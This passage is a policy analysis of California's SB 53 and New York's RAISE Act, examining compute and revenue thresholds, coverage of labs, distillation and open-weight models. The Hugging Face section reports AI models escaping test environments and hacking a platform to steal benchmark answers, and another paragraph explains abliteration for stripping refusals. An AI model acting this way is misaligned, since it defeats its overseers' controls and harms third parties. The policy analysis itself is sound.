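The most likely members are start-ups that were founded by well-known researchers and have raised sums that used to go only to established companies. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $3 billion, and Thinking Machines and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in 2025. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $192 million. Any of the three could pay for at least ten such runs if it spent the money on nothing else, and could clearly afford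 one while also paying staff and running experiments.

Outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has done it. Safe Superintelligence has released no product to test, so even Epoch's score-based method cannot be applied. If the company had trained a frontier model and kept it in-house, it would not have to publish a transparency report, and any incident reports it owed would be confidential. A company could therefore be in this class and comply with every duty without any public sign of it.

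### Conflicting counts

Published counts of who is covered disagree, partly because some count models and others count companies. The three models Shen and Lim counted came from two developers, OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected in May 2025 that 10 models would exceed 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies are covered, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

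Brookings also states that no current foundation model meets the compute threshold, because 10^26 is "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". This is wrong, and the error doesn't depend on any contested estimate. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B more than a year before SB 53 became law. Meta's published figures show that the threshold is only 2.6 times that model's training compute, which is less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). xAI released Grok 3 seven months before Newsom signed the law. For Grok 3 to fall below the threshold, Epoch's estimate would have to be more than 4.6 times too high, and xAI's own description of the run would have to be badly misleading.

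Brookings' two statements are also hard to reconcile. If no model had crossed the compute threshold, the law could cover only companies that had begun a training run that would cross it, so five to eight companies would have had to be partway through their first such runs at once. The discrepancy seems to arise because Brookings describes the revenue test as a separate way for a company to be covered, "in addition to" the compute test, while the statute requires a company to meet both.

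Brookings's count of companies is still close to what the better evidence supports. The table's five probable members match the bottom of its range, and adding Microsoft and Amazon would make seven. But the five companies Brookings names include Microsoft, which has no known qualifying training run, and omit xAI, for which the evidence is strongest.

Shen and Lim give a maximum fine of $10 million and say that California's attorney general can adjust the definition of a large developer, but neither is true of the enacted law. These errors don't affect their count of models, which comes from Epoch's data and remains a reasonable picture of what outsiders knew in the autumn of 2025.

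Epoch's projection is more doubtful as a guide to the present. Its summary, updated in or after September 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, with only slightly more compute than Grok 3. If runs had kept growing fivefold a year, another company should have passed Grok 4 long ago. Either the largest runs grew more slowly than expected or companies stopped disclosing enough for Epoch to measure them, and probably both happened to some degree.

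### Companies that have acted as covered

No state official tells a company in advance which class it belongs to. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies that develop foundation models and do business in New York to assess for themselves whether they qualify. Each company has training logs and financial accounts that outsiders lack, so its behavior is useful evidence of its class.

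A published safety framework does not prove that a company considers itself covered. The New York State Senate's amending bill includes a finding that major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice." At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon and Mistral, promised to publish one. Amazon and Microsoft did so in February 2025, months before California passed SB 53.

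A framework written to comply with SB 53 is stronger evidence that a company considers itself covered. Anthropic published one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. xAI issued a new framework dated 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

OpenAI's response to an accusation also suggests that it is covered by SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without precautions that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the violation. It argued about what the framework meant and did not claim to be outside the law, which would have ended the dispute if true.

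A framework that cites SB 53 shows only that a company is covered or thinks it may soon be. Publishing early takes little work for a company that already has a voluntary framework, and a company that expects to reach the compute threshold soon has good reason to do it, because the duty begins on the first day of the training run. A company still outside the law also risks no fine by publishing, since the penalties for breaking a framework apply only to large frontier developers. For Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the compute evidence makes it much more likely that they are already covered than that they only expect to be.

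### New York's registration portal

Registration in New York should provide better evidence of which companies are covered. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced that the state would start directing large developers to register in November, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), a local news report. The registration portal opened on 10 November. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs it.

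As of early December, no company is publicly known to have registered. The portal is behind a login, as Bot Mutiny notes, and DIGIT has not yet published a list. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that will have to register, which is a reasonable expectation, but it does not report that either has done so. It also describes the law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, without mentioning the compute test. By that description, the law would wrongly include thousands of firms.

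A registering company must give its business names, its New York offices and three contacts. If it is privately held, it must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or who did in the previous five years. For a listed company the threshold is 50 percent. The act does not explicitly require training compute or revenue figures, but DIGIT decides what else the form must contain and could require both. Under the act, DIGIT must leave the contact details out of the published list, which suggests that it may publish the rest. If published, the ownership details would help outsiders apply the affiliate rule.

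Even a list containing only the names of registered companies would reveal information that companies have not made public. Revenue alone does not require a company to register, so one that registers is in effect stating that it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. If Microsoft or Amazon appeared on the list, that would be the first solid public evidence that it had crossed the compute threshold. Meta's appearance would remove most of the doubt about its row in the table.

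A missing name would be harder to interpret, because the company might be below the threshold, might have decided that its models have no connection with New York, or might not have filed. DIGIT can fine an unregistered large developer $1,000 a day after a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year, a trivial sum for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek more for failing to file a required document, but her new enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes. A state spokesperson declined to detail how New York would act against companies that fail to register, Chip Dispatch reports.

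Only large frontier developers have to register, so the list will also omit frontier developers below the revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence would not appear on it even if it had trained the world's largest model.

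## Whether training compute picks out the most capable models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, but their training used too little compute to meet the legal definition of a frontier model.

The compute threshold can miss capable models trained with relatively little compute, and it can cover ordinary models trained with a lot. There is now solid evidence of the first error, but the evidence for the second is mostly forecasts, which Anthropic's disclosure suggests were too high.

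### What Anthropic disclosed

The figure came out in a discussion of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement about 10^26 operations to him. According to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the models in many cases used "considerably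 less".

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), summarizes remarks that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same day. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. Laboratories usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that publishing would have some downside for Anthropic, but thought the issue had become too important to keep quiet about.

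McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes. This matters legally because the statutes add both to the original run. Anthropic's count therefore matches the statutory one in its main parts, but the totals could still differ. As explained above, the wording of the state laws seems to include repeated calculations that engineers normally leave out, which can raise a total by as much as a third. A model that Anthropic puts at 8 × 10^25 operations might therefore exceed the threshold on a strict official's count, but one at 3 × 10^25 would not.

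Anthropic did not name the models or publish a total for each, so outsiders have had to guess which ones fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the wording is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having exceeded it, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov would put Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below it. If that is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models but not the ones just behind them.

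Nesov's guesses deserve some caution, since the disclosure had just overturned an earlier one. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit number format. The revised guess is that Anthropic used half as much hardware and the slower 16-bit format, which cuts the number of operations to about a quarter.

The disclosure also covers only one company. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but concedes Anthropic has no access to their training data. OpenAI or Google may well have a larger share of their models above the compute threshold.

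### A covered company with uncovered models

Anthropic is presumably still a large frontier developer, since "most" implies that at least one of the year's models used more than 10^26 operations.

The duties on transparency reports, frameworks and incidents don't cover Claude models below the compute threshold. Anthropic publishes long safety documents with its models anyway, but it could stop doing so for these models without violating any of the three acts.

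The framework might close part of this gap, because a developer must keep the promises in it even where no statute required them. If Anthropic's framework contains a promise about all Claude models, the state could argue that breaking it for a small model is a violation. Anthropic could answer that a statutory framework applies only to frontier models and that anything else in the document is voluntary. A company can avoid this dispute by limiting its promises to models above the compute threshold.

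Outsiders also can't tell when a required report is missing unless they know how much compute was used to train the model. If Anthropic released a model in January with no transparency report, either the company broke the law or the model was below the compute threshold.

Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both probably continue pretraining existing models instead of starting from scratch for every release. A series of releases could then cross the compute threshold at the third or fourth version without the company describing them any differently.

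A company with Anthropic's methods but not its biggest models is the more worrying case. It could train a whole family of models at 6 × 10^25 operations each, some of them as good as the Claude models in question, and never become a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Illinois's definition uses the present tense, so a developer that the state now covers could argue that it no longer qualifies once it trains only models below the threshold.

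In AGORA's copy of the text, SB 53 includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. But the Claude models below the compute threshold came from one of the largest developers, and some were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

### How better algorithms lower the count

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations and no new chips. They choose better training data, redesign the model to learn more from each example, or find settings that waste less of the training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that such improvements reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by about sixfold a year.

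If that rate holds, the operations needed after *t* years to match a model that took 10^26 are:

operations = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

The answer is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The sixfold rate is an estimate, so the table also gives results for a slower and a faster rate.

| Time since a model took 10^26 operations | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Tenfold gain a year |
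|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

Even at the slowest rate in the table, a developer needs only a third of the operations to match a model that was at the threshold last year. Any fixed threshold will therefore go out of date, and the exact rate affects how soon a lower one would.

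Grok 3's training took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold of 10^26. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, matching Grok 3 would take 10^26 operations by December 2025, about ten months after its release. On these assumptions, by the time SB 53 took effect, a developer could have trained a model as good as Grok 3 without crossing the threshold.

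Models trained with less compute than the statutory threshold have become far more capable, but the threshold has stayed at 10^26 operations, a figure that originated in the executive order of October 2023. If the sixfold annual rate had held since then, a developer in October 2026 could get from 10^26 operations what would have taken 216 times as many three years earlier. At a threefold rate, the multiple would be 27.

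These calculations oversimplify by applying a single efficiency figure to every model and every skill. Some improvements work only in very large training runs, and one that helps with coding may do little for biology. Ho and colleagues' rate also describes general capability, while the laws focus more on the ability to help someone build a weapon.

Greater efficiency also doesn't necessarily push the best models below the threshold, because a company can use the compute it saves to train a better model. Nesov illustrates this with another set of guesses. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and later improvements in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a new model at the same level would still take 10^26 operations and a better one would take more. Compute would then still identify the single strongest model at a given time, but the threshold would miss a growing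 number of models as capable as the strongest from a year or so earlier.

The sixfold rate may also be too slow as a forecast. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish also calls computing resources an important foundation for AI research. The two views are compatible because researchers need a great deal of computing for the experiments that reveal better methods. The state definitions count that computing only if it goes into the finished model.

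### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Kaplan's data on pretraining loss show more directly how capability has become less closely tied to training compute. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, an index of general capability. The OpenAI models in the same comparison differ more widely.

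| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, so nearly all of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 must come from what OpenAI did afterwards. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than the others at predicting text, yet it finished 12 points behind o3. GPT-4.5 is also the OpenAI model that outside analysts have placed above the compute threshold, while nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3 is above it. The law quite possibly treats GPT-4.5 as a frontier model but not o3, even though o3 is more capable.

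However, the table is an imperfect test of the compute threshold, because loss is measured before reinforcement learning, while the statutory total includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had used as many operations for o3's reinforcement learning as for the first stage of GPT-4.5, the two models' statutory totals would be similar. The figures do show that the size of the first stage has become a poor guide to capability. Total compute is also a poor guide if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used in the first stage. The three Sonnet models suggest that it can, assuming that the later versions did not need an enormous second stage.

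Overall capability also began to rise faster at about the time developers turned to these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. According to the paper, this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with these methods causing the faster growth but doesn't prove it, since developers were changing many other things at once.

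Reasoning models also do much of their computing after training. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a short answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 operations, and an answer that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16, a hundred times as many. The extra computing may give the user a much better answer, but no computing done after training counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations.

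In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an essay for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado therefore concludes that training compute is a poor measure for reasoning models. A fixed training total also can't reflect that two customers can use the same model at very different levels of capability, depending on how much they pay per answer. A developer can even improve a released model by letting it run longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

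### Distillation and other ways to shrink a model

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, usually called the teacher, and records its answers. It then trains a smaller model, the student, to produce the same answers. If the developer has full access to the teacher, it can also record the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities give the student much more information than the chosen token alone, because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely.

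Training the student can take little compute because it learns from the outputs of a teacher trained in a far larger run. Suppose the teacher has 400 billion active parameters and its developer used 4 × 10^26 operations to train it. The student has 40 billion parameters and first trains on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of answers, which takes 8 × 10^23 operations, and the student trains on them for another 2.4 × 10^23. The total is about 4.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the compute threshold, even if the operations used to generate the answers count.

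A student model rarely matches its teacher on everything, and it tends to do best on the kinds of questions the developer asked the teacher. It can still be far more capable than one would expect from its own training compute. This may partly explain Anthropic's disclosure. Nesov speculates that some of Opus 4.8's capability could come from distilling the larger Mythos 5, but there is no public confirmation.

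Maldonado lists three more techniques that let developers get a capable model without a large training run. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits. Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least. Sparse upcycling copies parts of an ordinary model to make the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, then trains the new model further.

Maldonado's point is technically sound, but these three techniques are much less useful than distillation for keeping a model below the legal threshold. Each one modifies an existing model, and the statutory count includes the original model's training run. Pruning a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations does not remove those operations from its count. Distillation produces a new model, so the count starts with that model's own training run.

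### Forecasts that ordinary models will cross the line

Before December, critics of the compute threshold worried at least as much that it would cover less capable models as that it would miss capable ones. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most models in a category that legislators intended for a handful of systems would then be well behind the leading models of the time. Maldonado calls this a compliance tax on developers whose models come nowhere near posing a catastrophic risk, and adds that it would make rules meant for exceptional cases less targeted.

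Anthropic's disclosure weakens this forecast. The forecast extrapolates from past growth in training compute, and outsiders had to estimate many of the past totals. If those estimates were too high, as Anthropic reports for its own models, future models will cross the threshold later than projected. The delay could be short. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch estimates, an overestimate by a factor of two delays the crossing by about five months, and one by a factor of four by about ten.

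The more serious problem is that the forecast assumes developers will keep using more compute for each new model. Anthropic released most of its 2026 models below a threshold that it reached in 2025 according to Epoch's estimates, and some of them were still at the frontier. A company that can sell a leading model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has less reason to use several times as much compute on every release. It will probably save the largest runs for a few models and derive or train the others with less compute. If other companies do the same, the count for 2027 will be well under 30.

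The estimate of more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030 is harder to dismiss. It remains possible, though it now looks high. Chips keep improving, and the largest training runs are probably still growing. Nesov expects Anthropic's next very large run to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the threshold. Once the leading companies train at that scale, second-rank companies will be able to afford runs of 10^26.

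Even if the forecast came true, the burden would grow more slowly than the number of models, because a developer's twentieth frontier model requires little more than a transparency report and some updates to its existing framework. The compliance tax that Maldonado describes would fall mainly on companies above the revenue threshold that have only one, unremarkable frontier model.

A model that barely crosses the threshold in 2030 will be ordinary compared with the best models of that year, but if algorithms keep improving, it will be far more capable than anything trained with 10^26 operations today. The statutes define catastrophic risk by deaths and dollar losses, not by a model's rank. If a certain level of skill in biology is dangerous in 2026, it will still be dangerous in 2030 unless defenses have improved. If risk is judged this way, 200 covered models may be the right number. Maldonado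 wants the category to stay small and track the most capable models, which makes sense if the main danger comes from new capabilities that nobody has yet learned to handle.

### The Hugging Face incident and SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly describes this as an attempt to obtain the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

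SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Constantin, relaying a report by Politico, writes that it fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The state also said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's (2026) article for the news site Mission Local, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. People have given different reasons why the law did not require a report, and only one of them would make the incident evidence against the compute threshold.

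That reason comes from McCandlish, who said that the law did not cover the incident because it relied on the 10^26 threshold. If the two models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, this is correct regardless of the incident's other details. But OpenAI has not published a training total for them, and McCandlish has said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. The claim must therefore rest on inference or on something that OpenAI or the state has said.

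The definition of a reportable incident is a better-supported explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the duty to report generally arises when unauthorized access or a loss of control leads to injuries or damage. This is close to the statute, which requires actual harm for three of its four kinds of incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and no one has suggested that it caused a billion dollars in property damage. A break-in that exposes confidential data is not enough to require a report.

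The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, doesn't require an injury, and OpenAI's case is weaker here. The models had certainly got around a control. An official could argue that leaving a test environment to steal the answers is deceptive, and that the exception for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't apply because this test was meant to measure skill. OpenAI could reply that breaking out is not the same as deceiving the developer, and that stealing benchmark answers doesn't show the increased catastrophic risk that the definition requires. The state's conclusion suggests that officials accepted something like OpenAI's argument, unless they decided the matter on the compute threshold and never considered this question.

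The third explanation is that the models were still in testing. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Being in testing explains why no transparency report was due, since that duty begins with release. It doesn't explain the missing incident report, because the definition of an incident is not limited to released models. The exception would be a model that was partway through training and had not yet reached 10^26 operations, but then the explanation is again the compute threshold.

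OpenAI's request is also modest evidence against McCandlish's explanation. The company knows how much compute its two models took, and it asked the state to cover "frontier models" at an earlier stage, as well as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. If the models had been below the compute threshold, the amendment would not have covered the incident that prompted it. But OpenAI may have been using "frontier" loosely, and Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks the request could also help the company by burdening its competitors.

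Senator Wiener's reaction supports the same conclusion. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower SB 53 over SB 1047. But SB 1047 would have used the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations in 2026, plus a cost condition. Preferring it in response to this incident makes sense only if the gap was in the duties, not the compute threshold.

On the public evidence, the documented reason for the lack of a report is the definition of an incident. The compute threshold may be another reason, but lowering it would probably not have produced a report. The state's own proposals are consistent with this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced on 18 November, refers to dozens of recent escapes from testing environments and includes a recommendation to expand incident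 reporting. Two days earlier, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported a lawsuit by Attorney General Rob Bonta, who blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. That accusation concerns how OpenAI protected its tests, so it doesn't settle whether the company owed the state a report.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is a suitable initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because it is correlated with capability and a developer can measure it early. The Joint California Policy Working Group took much the same position in 2025. Defenders of compute thresholds have rarely claimed that training compute measures how dangerous a model is.

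The strongest part of this argument is that a developer can tell from its compute budget, before training, whether the law will apply. It can learn what the model can do only by testing it afterwards, and tests can miss abilities that users discover later. Under a rule based on test scores, a company would not know whether it was covered until the model existed, when the risks of theft and internal use would already have begun. SB 53 calls for precautions against both risks, so it is useful for developers to know early whether the law applies.

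The compute threshold also exempts nearly all developers, including those of less capable systems, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as part of the design. A laboratory that spends $5 million on H100 time at the October 2026 transaction price gets about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the threshold. It can work out that it is exempt with simple arithmetic, without running safety tests or hiring a lawyer. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would require many such developers to test their models just to show that they are exempt.

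Compute also has an advantage over pretraining loss. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss because it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, because a developer can shift the number by changing its training or the format of the test, and because a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The statutory compute count includes reinforcement learning, so a developer can't lower its count by moving operations from one stage of training to another.

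Training compute still correlates with capability, but too loosely to rank models within about a factor of ten of each other, as the Claude models in question probably are. It still distinguishes models across larger gaps. Two years of sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency make up for a 36-fold difference in compute, but a model trained with 10^22 operations is a factor of 10,000 below the 10^26 threshold. No plausible improvement in algorithms would have put such a model among this year's most capable.

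That argument supports having a compute threshold, but it gives less support for setting it at 10^26 in 2026. A first filter should be low enough to miss few dangerous models, because later tests can exempt harmless models but apply only to those the filter has caught. McCandlish's recommendation of a threshold ten times lower, discussed in a later section, follows this logic. California set its threshold at a level that only a few models exceeded at the time, and Anthropic has since produced leading models below it.

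SB 53 also has no test of the model beyond training compute. The Working Group wanted the compute threshold to lead to closer scrutiny, but the statute's only other condition is that the developer have $500 million in revenue. Coverage therefore does not depend on a developer's test results, even if they show that a model below 10^26 operations is dangerous or that one above it is harmless.

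## Whether the revenue test misses small and open-weight developers

A developer does not have to publish a safety framework in two cases. If it has never begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, it has no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue. If it has begun to train such a model but its annual revenue is $500 million or less, it is exempt from the framework, the risk summaries, New York's registration and the fines, but must still meet the basic duties.

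| | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue of $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line crossed | Framework and all other duties (xAI) | Basic duties, no framework, no fines (possibly Safe Superintelligence) |
| Compute line not crossed | No duties (Alibaba, on public evidence) | No duties (Mistral) |

The revenue test excludes only developers that cross the compute line but earn too little (the top right cell), yet critics often blame it for gaps below the compute line (the bottom row). Trade groups opposing SB 53, in a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted the Joint California Policy Working Group's warning that small entities can build influential and risky models, as China's DeepSeek had shown. But DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the compute line, so DeepSeek would have had no duties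 under the law for that model even if California had dropped the revenue condition.

One way to tell which threshold, compute or revenue, exempts a developer is to ask whether the developer would need a framework if that threshold were removed.

| Developer | Without the revenue line | Without the compute line |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | Yes, if the states can reach it |
| Amazon | No | Yes |
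| DeepSeek | No | Depends on its affiliate High-Flyer's revenue |
| Z.ai | Only if it has crossed the compute line | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Only if it has crossed the compute line | No |

Alibaba's revenue exceeds $100 billion a year, so only the compute threshold or the limits of state jurisdiction could exclude it. As the New York State Senate's text is worded, the act would apply if Alibaba published the weights of a frontier model and a firm in Manhattan ran them. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) objected to the equally broad scope of New York's original bill. They argued that an open-source developer could not keep its model out of New York even if it prohibited use there, and that laws with such reach may violate the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state can burden interstate trade. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which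 invests in AI start-ups. Even if the act survived such a challenge, New York might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

### Laboratories with large funding and few sales

Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $3 billion and released no product, is the best current example of a lab that the revenue threshold might exempt. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has trained a frontier model. If it has, it must report incidents and be truthful in its statements about catastrophic risk, and California's whistleblower rules protect its safety staff. It must publish a transparency report only if it releases a model.

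The revenue test exempts a laboratory without a product from the duties that would suit it best. A large frontier developer must explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. A laboratory without a product can use its models only internally, so these summaries would be the state's main source of information about it.

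The legislature's stated purpose doesn't clearly justify the exemption. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the findings include the phrase "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A laboratory that has spent $200 million on a single training run may have few employees and no customers and still be at the frontier. New York's original test would have covered it. Morrison Foerster says the switch to revenue narrows the class of large developers.

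### Developers that give their models away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up some of the revenue it could have earned, because customers can run the model on their own machines and, depending on the license, other companies can sell access to it. The developer can still charge for its own hosted version, but it competes with everyone else who has a copy.

A developer can release a highly capable model while its revenue is well below the threshold. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of the revenue threshold, though the stock market valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026.

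According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, the company will earn $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, so it could not become a large frontier developer until January 2029. The revenue test matters only if Z.ai also crosses the compute threshold. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for one of Z.ai's older models was 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A newer model could exceed the threshold, but nobody has shown that one does.

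Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is harder to classify. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so only the active parameters count toward training compute. If 100 billion are active, Moonshot would have needed 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than ten times what it used for Kimi K2. A later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is closer to the threshold. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built it on the same base with substantially more reinforcement learning, and the statutory total includes the compute for both. Moonshot doesn't publish its revenue, so even if the model crossed the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the company needed a framework.

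Amazon's Ergo shows that an open-weight developer need not be small. Amazon released the model's weights on 1 December 2026, and two days later it led American open-weight models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Its label in Raschka's model gallery suggests that it has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. A model of that size would cross the compute threshold only if trained on about 300 trillion tokens, so Ergo is probably well below it. Amazon's revenue of about $700 billion is far above the revenue threshold, so the revenue test does not explain Ergo's exemption.

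If any of these companies crossed the compute threshold, publishing a model's weights would trigger the basic duties. The acts define deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. The report must include any general restrictions on use, which for an open-weight model would mainly be the terms of its license. Kimi K3 has a custom license, according to the news site TechInformed.

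The incident rules fit open-weight models badly. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but the developer of an open-weight model has authorized everyone to download the weights. The other kinds could still occur, but the developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers. California's reporting deadline begins when the developer discovers the incident, which may never happen.

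### Firms that modify other people's models

On the more natural reading of the statutes, a company that adapts an open-weight model has no obligations unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Airbnb, which uses Qwen, is the clearest named example. Its revenue of more than $10 billion a year is above the revenue threshold, so it is exempt only because of the compute threshold.

This exemption is reasonable for a company that teaches a model to answer questions about bookings. It is harder to defend when the modification removes the model's safeguards. One way to remove them is abliteration, which means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the model's parameters to suppress it. This takes so little compute that no plausible compute threshold would cover it, and the person doing it may be an anonymous hobbyist with no revenue.

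The original developer's responsibility for a modified copy is also unclear. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked for a sentence excluding models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified from a developer's duties, but California's enacted law has no such sentence. A developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", and a modified copy may or may not count as one. New York's act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a harm, which could include the person who modified the model. That provision may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't require anyone to assess the modified model before harm occurs.

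CSIS notes that the EU, by contrast, places some light transparency duties on fine-tuners. Even those duties would mostly reach identifiable companies, not the people most likely to remove safeguards on purpose.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Raschka measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

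Open-weight models have been this close before. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and several other leading releases were between two and six months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates an average lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The real gap is probably larger than these figures, since companies often have stronger models they have not released.

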